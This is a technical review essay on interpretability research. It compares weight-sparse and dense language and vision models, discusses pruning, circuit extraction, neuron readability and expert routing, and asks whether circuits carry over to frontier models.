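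Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran such tests on an ordinary dense model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple components, then searched for those needed to continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives that word a probability of 0.586. In the random test, a random amount of each discarded component stays switched on. In the adversarial test, an optimiser chooses the amounts to do as much damage as possible.

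| Search method | Components kept | Probability of "her" with the others ablated | Probability in the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The ordinary search found a circuit that predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, which is a warning sign. Random ablation alone did not fix the problem, since a search that used it kept 14 components and the probability of "her" still fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test.

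The 6 components almost exactly matched the two strongest paths in the larger circuit. One path carries the fact that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb. The components also produced "her" after "The lady lost", but they lacked whatever stops the model from predicting other words. An ordinary pruned circuit can therefore contain real parts of a computation and still be a badly incomplete account of it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this problem to affect much of the published work that finds circuits with masks.

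The adversary can also be too strong. Given enough steps, it finds combinations of small, normally harmless effects that break even a good explanation. After 320 steps, it could ruin the predictions of the paper's own decomposition by changing only components marked as unimportant. The paper doesn't treat complete robustness as the right goal, so someone has to decide how strong to make the adversary, and circuit size will depend on that choice.

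Another remedy replaces ablated activations with realistic ones. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that circuits found by zero or mean ablation can reflect how a network compensates for damage. It substitutes activations from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with a pronoun's gender reversed. Gao and colleagues had tried a similar method and found it too lenient. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them preserves the name, and the part of the circuit that copies it never appears to matter.

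The replication showed that sparse models can keep their advantage when researchers count nodes, but it used the pruning method it later criticised. A better comparison would apply adversarial pruning to a sparse and a dense model of equal loss. Both circuits would probably grow, and the ratio of their sizes could rise or fall.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid task pruning by studying individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers and tried to describe when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text and recorded the passages where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages have in common, such as "this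 token is a digit".

To score a guess, they kept the weight at zero except where the function said it should matter, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They called this the recovery. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function said it should not matter, and called the share repaired the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If a function's recovery is 0.9 and its inverse is 0.2, it scores 0.8. A weight passed if its function scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens. A function that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

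The strictest test rescored each function on ten new samples of text and required its average score to be reliably high. The table gives the percentage of sampled weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories (from the replication) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories (from the replication) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
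| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they share an architecture and a training text. The share of nonzero weights that were explainable was about six times as high in the sparse one. The four models ranked in the same order with other pass marks and with four different language models writing the functions, although the percentages varied a lot.

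Some of the gap could arise because each weight matters more when there are fewer of them. Many weights in the dense models have effects so small that measurement noise hides any pattern. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights of similar importance and still found the sparse models ahead, but the dense models had very few important weights to compare.

The explanations also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most only check for particular tokens. Scores can depend heavily on the kind of function allowed. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when functions could look back eight tokens. Some of the 85% of weights that failed in the Python model may have a description that these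 functions can't express.

This is the best evidence that sparse training changes the model, not just the circuits that pruning extracts. No one chose a task or searched for a combination of nodes, and the matched dense model scored much lower. At the level of single connections, sparse training creates the readable structure. A dense model might still have readable neurons or groups of weights that this test would miss.

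### Networks pruned after training

If having few connections were enough to make a network readable, pruning a trained network, which means removing some of its weights, should make it more readable. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They considered that pruning could help by removing surplus weights that obscure a simpler computation, hurt by forcing concepts to share units, or make no difference. They counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions that activated it overlapped enough with regions people had labelled with one concept, such as a colour, texture or object.

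Pruning barely changed the number of interpretable units until only about 17% of the weights remained. Beyond that point, the number fell along with accuracy. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied circuits as well as units. Zhang pruned vision transformers by removing 70% or 90% of their weights, then retrained them to recover accuracy. At 70%, accuracy stayed within a few points of the original, but at 90% it fell by about 20 points. Zhang then used a learned mask, like that of Gao and colleagues, to extract a circuit for each of 100 kinds of image, such as American alligators.

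The extraction guarded against the failures found in the replication. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. The normalisation steps had to divide by at least as much as in the full model, which closed the loophole. Zhang also compared circuits only after trimming them to reproduce their models equally well.

The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original model's, but slightly more nodes (15.6–15.9% of all nodes, compared with 15.0%). Removing weights throughout the model would produce this drop in weights. The original model's circuits held 22.8% of its weights. With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits held 24.2% of those remaining, or 7.3% of the original total, which is about 3 times fewer.

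Pruning didn't make single neurons easier to interpret either. Zhang measured how well the neurons most important to a class separated its images from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.853 in the original model and 0.791 after removing 70% of the weights. But retraining the original without pruning lowered it to 0.773, so the decline came from retraining, not pruning.

Zhang also found that normalisation can bias a comparison between models. Without the safeguard, circuits from the original and the 70%-pruned model became much less faithful, while those from the 90%-pruned model barely changed. This made circuits in pruned models look smaller than they were. The same bias could affect the 16-fold result for language models, but its size and direction there can't be inferred from vision transformers.

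Masks can still find real structure when researchers take these precautions. Zhang pruned 70% of a model's weights without retraining, which badly damaged performance on some classes, and then restored only the removed weights in one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, summed over the classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%.

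However, *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) describes "sweet spots" at which pruned vision models are more interpretable and generalise better. The researchers measured interpretability with maps showing which pixels influence a prediction. Zhang's results are a reason for caution about such maps. A common test deletes the pixels that a map marks as important and checks how fast the model loses confidence. Pruned models scored better on this test, but they also lost confidence faster when pixels were deleted in random order, so the improvement reflected fragility.

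### Why training sparse may differ from pruning later

Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organised. Dense training doesn't push a network to keep a concept in one place, and deleting the weakest weights afterwards doesn't move the concept into one place.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the two procedures overlap. Gao and colleagues' models start dense and lose most of their weights during training, so in a sense they are also pruned networks. After each round of pruning, Frankle and Bau reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. The network could have learned a new organisation suited to its few connections, yet it didn't become more interpretable.

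Frankle and Bau's network was also much less sparse. It stayed accurate with as few as about 1 in 6 of its weights nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest language models. A unit that loses five-sixths of its inputs may still have hundreds left, which is too many to interpret.

Width may matter more than either, because pruning keeps the original units, and if a network has more features than neurons, some features must still share neurons after pruning. Gao and colleagues widened their models without adding nonzero weights, which improved both the circuits and the loss.

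*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that new units can help even after training. They replaced each weight matrix W of a trained dense model with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. This creates a new set of units between A and B, each with few inputs and outputs. On several language models, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections to reproduce the model equally well than circuits from other analysis methods.

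They also compared the factorised model with one trained sparse from the start, using versions of GPT-2 Small with 26.77 million nonzero weights. The factorised model reached a loss of 3.44 after a short round of retraining, while the model trained sparse reached 3.45 with about 140 times as much text. The two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit from the model trained sparse did little harm or improved its answers, so the search had not found the parts that model depends on.

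This comparison suggests that a dense model's computation can have a sparse description if the analysis is free to choose new units. It doesn't establish whether the original model uses those units, a question that also applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder. It also doesn't show that sparse training is unnecessary, because the model that Yan and colleagues trained was far denser than the models with the cleanest circuits, with about 68% of its weights at zero and no limit on activations.

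Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the beginning, which would test whether timing matters when the architecture is the same. To separate timing from width, researchers would also need to train a much wider dense model and prune it to the same number of weights. If its circuits shrank as much as those of a wide model trained sparse, the extra units would explain the benefit better than the timing would.

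## How sparse and readable networks are without added sparsity pressure

If sparsity pressure only reveals structure, models trained without it should have that structure too. In tests by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, few individual weights in dense models had a describable role, but whole neurons may still be readable. Ordinary models have sparse activity, and in 2026 several groups reported that most neurons in these models are readable. Other researchers dispute how much this shows.

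### Activations become sparse in ordinary training

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted the active neurons in transformers trained without a sparsity penalty. Their models used ReLU, so a neuron was either active or exactly zero. In T5-Base, a language model, about 50% of neurons were active on a given token before training, because a random weighted sum is as likely to be positive as negative. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, with a range of 1.1% to 12.0% across layers.

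On about 410,000 tokens, every neuron in the first layer was active at least occasionally, and about 93.5% of them were active less than 10% of the time. The low average therefore did not come from a few very active neurons and many dead ones.

Li and colleagues found that image classifiers became sparse even when trained on data without natural structure, which suggests that the sparsity does not depend on sparse structure in the data. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active when the labels were random, or when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers also trained a network on an unlimited supply of random images with random labels, so that it could neither find a pattern nor memorise the examples. Some middle layers then had 10–20% of their neurons active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

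Li and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself makes neurons less active early in training. Suppose a network's last layer outputs Va, where a is the list of activations and each neuron i adds aᵢ times a random vector vᵢ. If the target is y and the loss is ½‖Va − y‖², the slope of the loss with respect to one active neuron is

aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · y

The vectors have a mean of zero and are unrelated to one another and to the target, so the last two terms average to zero. The first term is always positive. At the start of training, an active neuron therefore adds noise to the output on average, and gradient descent reduces its activation. This argument no longer applies once training has fitted the vectors to the targets. In T5, the share of active neurons fell early in training and then stayed roughly stable.

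Few neurons are active at once even in a classifier trained on random pixels, which contain no objects to recognise. Sparse activity is therefore not evidence that neurons represent anything meaningful.

Ordinary networks also tolerate extra activation sparsity. Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer that could use only the 128 strongest of the 3,072 neurons in each layer. It reached 74.83% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.85% without the limit. When 80% of the training labels were random, the limit raised accuracy from 25.4% to 30.8%.

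### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Sparse activity would mean more if a small set of neurons could account for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, with sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the model's units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, froze the rest at their average activations and calculated

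faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

m is the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, and m_none is its value when every unit is frozen. A circuit that fully reproduces the model's average difference has a faithfulness of 1. They also froze the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring faithfulness close to 0 if the circuit is complete.

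About 200 MLP neurons scored close to the ideal value on both tests, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller at the same faithfulness. In earlier comparisons, neurons had done much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed that gap with two changes.

One change was to measure neurons before the down-projection, the matrix that turns an MLP layer's neuron activations into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had used the entries of that vector as the units of comparison, but each entry combines contributions from all the neurons in the layer. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 that writes along (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the output, so its effect takes four numbers to describe instead of one. Measuring before the down-projection made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the layer's nonlinear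 function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, and nothing similar acts on the output entries.

The other change was a better attribution method, a way to estimate every unit's effect without ablating each one. The simplest method multiplies a unit's activation by the slope of the model's score, but a slope can be misleading where a function curves. Llama's MLP layers use x × σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This function reaches its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so the simplest method attributes no effect to the input, even though the function's value is not zero.

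Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages slopes at several steps between a baseline and the real input, but it can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats σ(x) as a constant. In the example, σ(x) is 0.22, so the input gets a credit of −1.28 × 0.22, or −0.28, which is exactly the function's value. RelP also holds attention patterns and normalisation factors constant. These simplifications affected only the ranking, because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model. RelP needs one pass back through the network, whereas their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

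These results suggest that measured circuit size depends partly on how it is measured, though Arora and colleagues do not draw this inference. With the same model and task, the choice of unit alone changed circuit size about 100-fold, more than the 16-fold gap between OpenAI's sparse and dense models. The OpenAI circuits already used neurons measured before the down-projection, but they also counted single channels of the residual stream. Those channels are natural units in a weight-sparse model but much less so in a dense one, so part of the 16-fold gap may come from measuring the dense model in unsuitable units.

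The connections between Llama's neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections between them, and needed about 100,000 of those connections to get above 80% faithfulness. The string-closing circuit in the sparse model had nine connections. The two counts are not directly comparable, partly because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes. Even so, the difference suggests that ordinary training can produce a small set of important neurons without making the connections between them sparse.

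Some of the neurons also match recognisable steps in the model's reasoning. When Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues used RelP to identify 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron from the capital group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

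These interventions are good evidence that the selected neurons do roughly what their descriptions suggest, although intervening on one of the six groups, the one for the general idea of a state, did not change the model's top answer. The interventions provide little evidence about the other 234 neurons.

### The case that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that neurons in general are readable, not just those in selected circuits. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles", each of which can have its own job. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

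Some of that difference comes from better tools. Because one automated tool looked only at the preceding text, it attributed several unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word was "boat".

Cammarata also reinterprets the image-model examples that convinced many researchers neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responded to a V shape that both have. Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so the circuit is not evidence that the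 network stored the feature there.

Retraining InceptionV1, the image model behind these examples, provides more direct evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a new version with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons is therefore unlikely to explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated concepts.

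The same experiment shows that ordinary training doesn't always give readable neurons. Both versions learned from the same images without added sparsity pressure, so the architecture made the difference. The architecture may also explain a conflicting result from AlexNet, an image classifier that is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the same later improvements. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than those based on principal components, which involve no sparsity pressure.

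Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

People can find a connection between almost any two things, which weakens this explanation. A stricter test would mix pairs of meanings from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons and have blinded raters judge whether each pair was related. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as one thing, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

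### Testing neurons by what they do

Tigges and colleagues followed the essay in November with systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model whose loss rose by only 2.9% without the weakest 92.2% of its expert neuron activations. If a model's loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 5.6%. The strongest activations therefore account for most of the model's performance, though the weak ones still contribute a little.

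They then traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the resulting patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Having one mode is a looser standard than monosemanticity, because a neuron with a single mode can still respond to seemingly unrelated kinds of text.

The analysis also includes random-direction baselines, which help separate what is special about neurons from what the method would find along any direction. A rough calculation shows why neurons could stand out for sparsity. The activity of a random mixture of many neurons tends to be nearly Gaussian, and the strongest 7.8% of Gaussian values carry only about 38% of the total squared activity, so removing the rest would discard most of the signal. The baselines are especially important for modes, because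 a clustering method can sort almost any set of patterns into a few groups.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and simulated its strong activations from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that their procedure could repair at best. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron rather than merely summarising old examples.

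Researchers can also study what a neuron outputs instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the prompt is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one simple function when judged by its output, even though it looks polysemantic from its inputs and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

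Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single feature, because a neuron can pass this test even if its inputs are unrelated. The "John" neuron does, and other parts of the model still have to distinguish the two Johns.

The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates a neuron's output into words. The lens averages how small changes inside a model affect its later computation across many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they introduce an improved version that mostly discards those positions. Noise could make Shone and Dunlap's count too high or too low, and the lens could easily miss a contribution that no word describes.

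Shone and Dunlap also addressed two older objections to studying neurons. The first is that a direction's meaning changes between layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

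In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A single neuron can therefore be readable and useful without carrying all the information a model has about a topic.

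### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the result holds more widely, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the fewest neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

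| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in T5, where widening the MLP layers lowered the percentage of neurons that were active but increased how many were active. The number matters more for understanding a model. A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would have to cover roughly 286,000 activations.

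Part of the increase may come from the 2.9% limit, which is stricter for larger models because they usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller absolute amount. But that is unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase. The counts also don't conflict with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because those circuits explain only a preference between two verbs, whereas this test requires preserving the model's predictions about text in general.

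How sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts chosen for each token, but they left intact a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. If one ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs about 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is still sparse.

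These measurements show how many neurons a model needs, not whether a person can understand them, so they do not test Cammarata's 90% estimate. A model could need hundreds of thousands of neurons on every token even if each neuron had one clear function.

### Unusual text and incomplete explanations

Estimates of readability also depend on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that success on familiar text is not enough, because interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post calls for tests on gibberish, "glitch tokens" that cause strange behaviour, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

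If a neuron does something unexpected in 1 out of 10,000 of its strong activations, a researcher who examines 1,000 strong activations at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. But a jailbreak could produce that activation every time. The agents in the Tigges study wrote new text to fit the descriptions. Searching for text that breaks a description would better test this objection.

Other researchers doubt that readable neurons bring anyone close to understanding a whole model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes two sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and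 thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.

Hilton's estimate could be right even if most neurons are readable, because describing each neuron does not explain how they work together. In Llama, even a partial account of verb agreement needed about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe them.

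### Expert routing as a form of sparsity pressure

Many current models are already under some sparsity pressure, because mixture-of-experts routing leaves most of their neurons unused on any one token. Arora and colleagues suggest that sparsity helps transformers perform well, so architectural changes may have favored it. They cite expert routing as an explicit example and gated MLPs, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through, as a possible indirect one. Readable neurons in a mixture-of-experts model might therefore result from its design.

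In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied how routing affects toy networks that compress 100 artificial features and then reconstruct them. A dense network compressed the features into 20 dimensions. Three other networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, and a router chose 1, 2 or 5 experts for each input. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension. As the number of experts rose, the number of features per dimension fell toward one, the point at which features no longer need to overlap.

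Routing reduces overlap because features in different experts can't interfere with each other. Suppose there are 20 features and at most two are active at a time. A network could have a separate two-dimensional expert for each of the 190 possible pairs, and each expert could represent its two features without overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a general version of this construction. It shows how a network can choose an expert instead of making features overlap, though it needs an impractical number of experts when there are many features.

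Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the effect to network sparsity, the share of experts that are active. But that share stayed between 20% and 25% in the comparison with 20 dimensions, so the result shows the effect of dividing a network into more experts. They did vary the share in even smaller networks, with one active expert out of as many as three, and the experts again generally had less overlap than the dense network.

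Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean that the experts' features overlap less, not that each feature has its own neuron. Two features can be at right angles and still be spread across the same two neurons, so the result is weaker evidence about readable neurons than it may seem. Experts also often failed to specialise. In networks with 10 experts and standard random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly.

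The dense network also had a lower loss than the others at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Overlapping features therefore helped it. Chaudhari and colleagues say they are unsure whether these results apply to real language models, whose experts, routing and data are much more complicated.

In real models, routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai measured a neuron's selectivity by how few distinct tokens produced its strongest activations. By this measure, expert neurons seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. If a router sends an expert mostly numbers, numbers will produce most of a neuron's strongest activations even if that neuron would respond to almost anything.

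To test this explanation, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, instead of the router. The neurons in two mixture-of-experts models still looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The result may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its routing depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested that model.

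The router is part of the model, so a neuron that receives only numbers does have a narrower function than one that receives all kinds of text. The architecture creates this simplicity. Researchers can use it, but it isn't evidence that neurons in a dense model would be equally selective.

Routing can't fully explain readable neurons, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B are both dense. These two models provide the best evidence that ordinary training produces readable neurons without added sparsity pressure. Researchers could measure how much routing adds by training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data to the same loss, then comparing their neurons on identical groups of tokens.

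## Whether circuits found in sparse models carry over to frontier models

Some circuits in sparse models are small enough to trace by hand, but people use frontier models. To apply findings from one to the other, a researcher might argue as follows:

1. A sparse model does a task with circuit C.
2. A frontier model does the same task equally well.
3. So the frontier model also uses C.

The conclusion also requires that models which do a task equally well use the same mechanism. One could argue more cautiously that finding C in a sparse model makes it more likely that a dense model uses C. This weaker claim also needs support, because sparse training favours mechanisms with few connections. If sparse training produces C nine times out of ten regardless of whether dense models use it, finding C in a sparse model doesn't change the odds that a dense model uses it.

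### Two algorithms for adding on a clock face

Modular addition, such as 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock, is a simple test of the missing premise. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The networks they studied in most detail arrange the numbers around circles, with each number t at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers.

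In the Clock algorithm, which earlier work had found, the network adds the two angles. This relies on identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

so the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which attention can do. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. Pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. This method needs absolute values but no multiplication, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

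The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 both equal 1. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

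Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. A standard one-layer transformer used Clock, while one with its attention fixed at a constant used Pizza. When they reduced the second network's number representations to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

They then trained networks with mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Every network in this comparison answered all the validation examples correctly, so accuracy did not indicate which algorithm a network had learned.

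Many networks used neither algorithm in its usual form. By Zhong and colleagues' strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers. Depth therefore affects the solution too, so a large model may not use the same mechanism as a small one.

Unlike frontier models, OpenAI's sparse models are small but very wide for their number of nonzero weights. Most also have unusually small attention heads and no explicit signal for a token's position. These design choices might affect which algorithm a model learns, even if sparsity itself does not.

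*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks still share one algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each cluster of neurons gives higher scores to answers at roughly even intervals, about four apart for one cluster in a Pizza network. The network adds the clusters' scores together, and the right answer gets the highest total because every cluster gives it a high score.

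If this is right, an abstract description can carry over between networks when a detailed one does not. But the abstract description predicts less. It applies equally to both kinds of network, so it can't explain why Pizza networks give lower scores to pairs that are nearly opposite. Because of this weakness, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33% when only one circle was left, and it failed completely at certain differences between the two inputs. With three circles, its accuracy reached 91%. Predicting where a network will fail therefore requires the detailed description.

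A single network may have more than one circuit for a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, given that several circuits can fit one behaviour. Suppose a network computes an answer along two separate paths, either of which is enough. A search for the smallest circuit will keep one path and discard the other, and a second search may do the reverse, giving two circuits that reproduce the behaviour but share no parts. A comparison between a sparse model and a dense one could therefore find a difference that comes only from the searches.

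### Shared difficulties and a shared mistake

Gao and colleagues offer some direct evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. The two kinds of model predict largely the same tokens poorly. The correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different seeds.

The correlation is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some tasks are hard or easy for models whatever mechanism they use. Almost any model will do badly at predicting an arbitrary variable name and well at closing a bracket after a short list. The correlation does support the second step of the argument, that the models perform alike, but Clock and Pizza networks also perform alike while using different algorithms.

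The long-list attack is better evidence, because the researchers derived it from a circuit. The sparse model averages its "open bracket" signal over the text, so a long list dilutes it. Suppose the model closes two brackets only if the average is above 0.075. A nested list with two open brackets among 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model closes both. After another 20 tokens with no open brackets, the average is 0.05 and the model closes only one. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

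The dense models may make this mistake for the same reason. Attention weights add up to 1, so any head that spreads its attention over the whole text will dilute the signal as the text grows. But a dense model could also fail, regardless of how it counts brackets, because long nested lists are rare in its training data.

A second attack could help separate these explanations. In the same example, putting a comment with a stray open bracket before a flat list doubles the average from 0.05 to 0.1, so the model should close two brackets instead of one. Gao and colleagues fooled the sparse model with such a comment. A dense model that averages should make the same error, but there is no particular reason to expect it from a model that has only had too little training on long lists.

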